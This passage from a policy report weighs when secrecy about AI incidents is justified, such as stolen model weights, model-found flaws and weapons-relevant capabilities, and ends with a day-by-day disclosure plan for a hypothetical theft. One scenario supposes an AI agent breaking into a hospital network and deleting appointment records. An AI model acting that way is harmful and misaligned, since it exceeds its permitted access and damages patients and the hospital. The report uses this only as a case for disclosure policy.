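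When a model finds an unpatched flaw, the tests mostly agree, because a short delay under published rules, like Project Zero's, satisfies them. They conflict if an intelligence agency finds the flaw and wants to use it. The Tshwane Principles allow secrecy about military capabilities for as long as the information is operationally useful, and EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, was useful to the NSA for more than five years. The Principles would also require the agency to show that the benefit of secrecy outweighed the danger to everyone who used Windows, but in practice the agency would make most of that argument in secret.

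*A capability that helps people make weapons.* Voters need to know that a model can help someone design a lethal virus and what its developer has done about it, but they don't need to know the method. The Tshwane Principles require an end date for every secret. That suits a software flaw awaiting a patch better than a virus, whose recipe may be just as dangerous in ten years. It makes more sense for outside scientists to review the secret regularly and check whether the method has become public or a vaccine has made it harmless. Jason Ross Arnold's classification system would work well for the method, as long as officials did not also use it to classify the fact that the model had the ability.

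Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's network and deletes appointment records. The hospital needs to know at once exactly what the agent did. Patients and other hospitals need to know soon afterwards, but details of any flaws the agent used can stay secret until they are fixed. Under the Tshwane Principles, a company may cite national security only if a responsible public authority authorises or confirms the claim, so the developer could not use it alone to avoid embarrassment. The decision is harder if the hospital also wants silence because it fears lawsuits over its weak security. Secrecy is justified to protect patients' records but not the hospital's reputation, and a regulator who also hears from the patients could tell which of these it would protect.

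*A government's own misuse of AI.* An interior ministry might use an AI agent to search journalists' phone records without a warrant. The Tshwane Principles call for the public to be fully informed of any illegal surveillance, while protecting the privacy of the people spied on. Officials might answer that secrecy protects frank discussion among ministers. The British government argued this when it refused to release Cabinet minutes about military action in Iraq, according to Leiden University's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026). Pozen replies that frank discussion requires secrecy about what people said, but not about whether they met or what they then did. The ministry should not decide anything alone, because it is the suspect. Sagar's defence of leaks is strongest here, since the leaker would be exposing an abuse and would probably do little harm to public safety.

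The table gives the recommendations that seem best in all six cases, including the undetected thief. Under current American and British law, officials could often only ask a private company to follow them.

| Case | What to withhold | From whom | Until when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state stole the weights and does not know that anyone noticed | The theft at first, then only sources and methods | The public; threatened developers and key legislators get a private briefing | 30 days, renewable once | A named official, then an independent judge for renewal |
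| Weights are already online | How the thief got in | The public | The developer closes the gap | The developer, with any software vendor involved |
| A model found an unpatched flaw | Details that help an attacker | Everyone except people who can fix it | A fix or a set deadline | The finder, under published rules |
| A capability helps make weapons | The method | Everyone except vetted defenders | No set date; yearly review | A panel that includes outside scientists |
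| An agent harmed a third party | Unpatched flaws and private data | The public; the victim learns everything relevant | Flaws until a fix; basic facts for a few days | A regulator, after hearing the victim |
| The government misused AI | Victims' names and genuine intelligence sources | The public; courts and inspectors see everything | The danger to those people ends | A court or inspector outside the agency |

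### A stolen model, day by day

The hardest case is the first row of the table, the hypothetical theft from the start of this report, in which police are watching one copy of a hacking model on a rented server. Secrecy serves a real purpose there but also does real harm.

On Monday, day 0, the developer discovers the theft and calls the FBI. Investigators soon suspect a foreign intelligence service, which seems unaware that anyone has noticed.

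On day 1 an official asks the company in writing to stay silent. The request names the official, covers only the theft and the surveillance, gives the reason and expires on day 30. Thirty days is the longest first delay the US Attorney General can grant under the stock market rules. Nearly everyone would accept a short silence at this stage, though Thompson would do so only if the government had already published its policy on such requests. Pozen's objections carry less weight here because he was mainly writing about secret government policies and allowed that information about adversaries might be different.

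By day 3, officials have told the vendor of the storage software the thief exploited, the rival developers that use it, the cybersecurity agency, and the intelligence committees' leaders from both parties. The rule should name these positions in advance. Otherwise officials could choose friendly legislators, as Sagar would expect. If an allied government supplied the clue that identified the thief, officials should also agree with it now on a date for ending the secrecy. Abazi (2015), in *Secrecy and oversight in the European Union*, points out that when several institutions share a secret, an outsider may need permission from all of them. Without an agreed date, the ally could block the announcement on day 30.

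Also on day 3, the developer starts giving makers of important software access to the same model, as in Project Glasswing. The developer can truthfully tell them that the model is good at finding flaws and that access is urgent, without mentioning the theft. It should not invent a cover story. Pozen considers a secret deeper when officials protect it by misleading people, and a vendor that discovered the lie would be less likely to cooperate next time.

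The storage vendor has a fix ready on day 10. It should release the fix without saying how it learned of the flaw, because every other customer is exposed until the fix comes out. Investigators might want to hold it back, because the thief could notice the update and guess the reason, but software companies publish fixes all the time.

On day 21 the rented server goes offline. The thief has moved the copy, and police have lost their lead. The reason given in the written request no longer applies, and under the Tshwane Principles officials may keep information secret only for as long as necessary. But software makers are still fixing flaws, and officials want to keep the secret for the remaining nine days to give them time. This may be a good reason, but it was not the one in the request. In the *Spycatcher* case, British ministers changed their reasons, and judges held the later ban unjustified.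 Officials should therefore have to make a new request to a different person, who could ask the software makers how much the extra days would help.

If the server is still active on day 30, the investigators will probably ask for more time. Under the Tshwane Principles, extending a secret beyond its normal limit requires exceptional circumstances and a new decision by someone else. An independent judge would be a good choice, though Sagar would point out that the judge will mostly see what the investigators choose to show. New tests comparing the stolen model with freely downloadable ones would give the judge some independent evidence. If the stolen model is no better, the theft adds little danger and warning people is less urgent, but the surveillance also does less to protect them. The extension should end on day 60 at the latest.

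If an engineer at the company decides on day 35 that the public ought to know, Sagar's conditions would require her to wait, because a lawful delay with an end date and an independent judge is not an abuse of power. The Tshwane Principles would give her more freedom. They would protect her from punishment for disclosing classified information if she counts as a private citizen. If her employer works for the government, she might count as a public employee, who would normally have to raise the concern internally or with an oversight body first, unless lives were in imminent danger. If officials were still demanding silence on day 61, she would have a much better case under either standard.

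The company and the government announce the theft together, on day 30 if nobody has extended the delay. They say when it happened, which model the thief took, roughly what the model can do and which updates people should install. They also say who asked for the delay, who approved it, how long it lasted and why. They leave out how investigators traced the thief and the name of the employee whose account the thief used.

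By day 90 an investigator from outside both organisations publishes a fuller report, which compares the harm officials expected from early disclosure with what they learned while they waited. The Tshwane Principles suggest reviewing remaining secrets at least every five years, which is far too slow for most facts about an AI model; a yearly review would suit those better. The identity of an informant inside the foreign intelligence service may need to stay secret for longer, because that person could be in danger long after the stolen model is obsolete.
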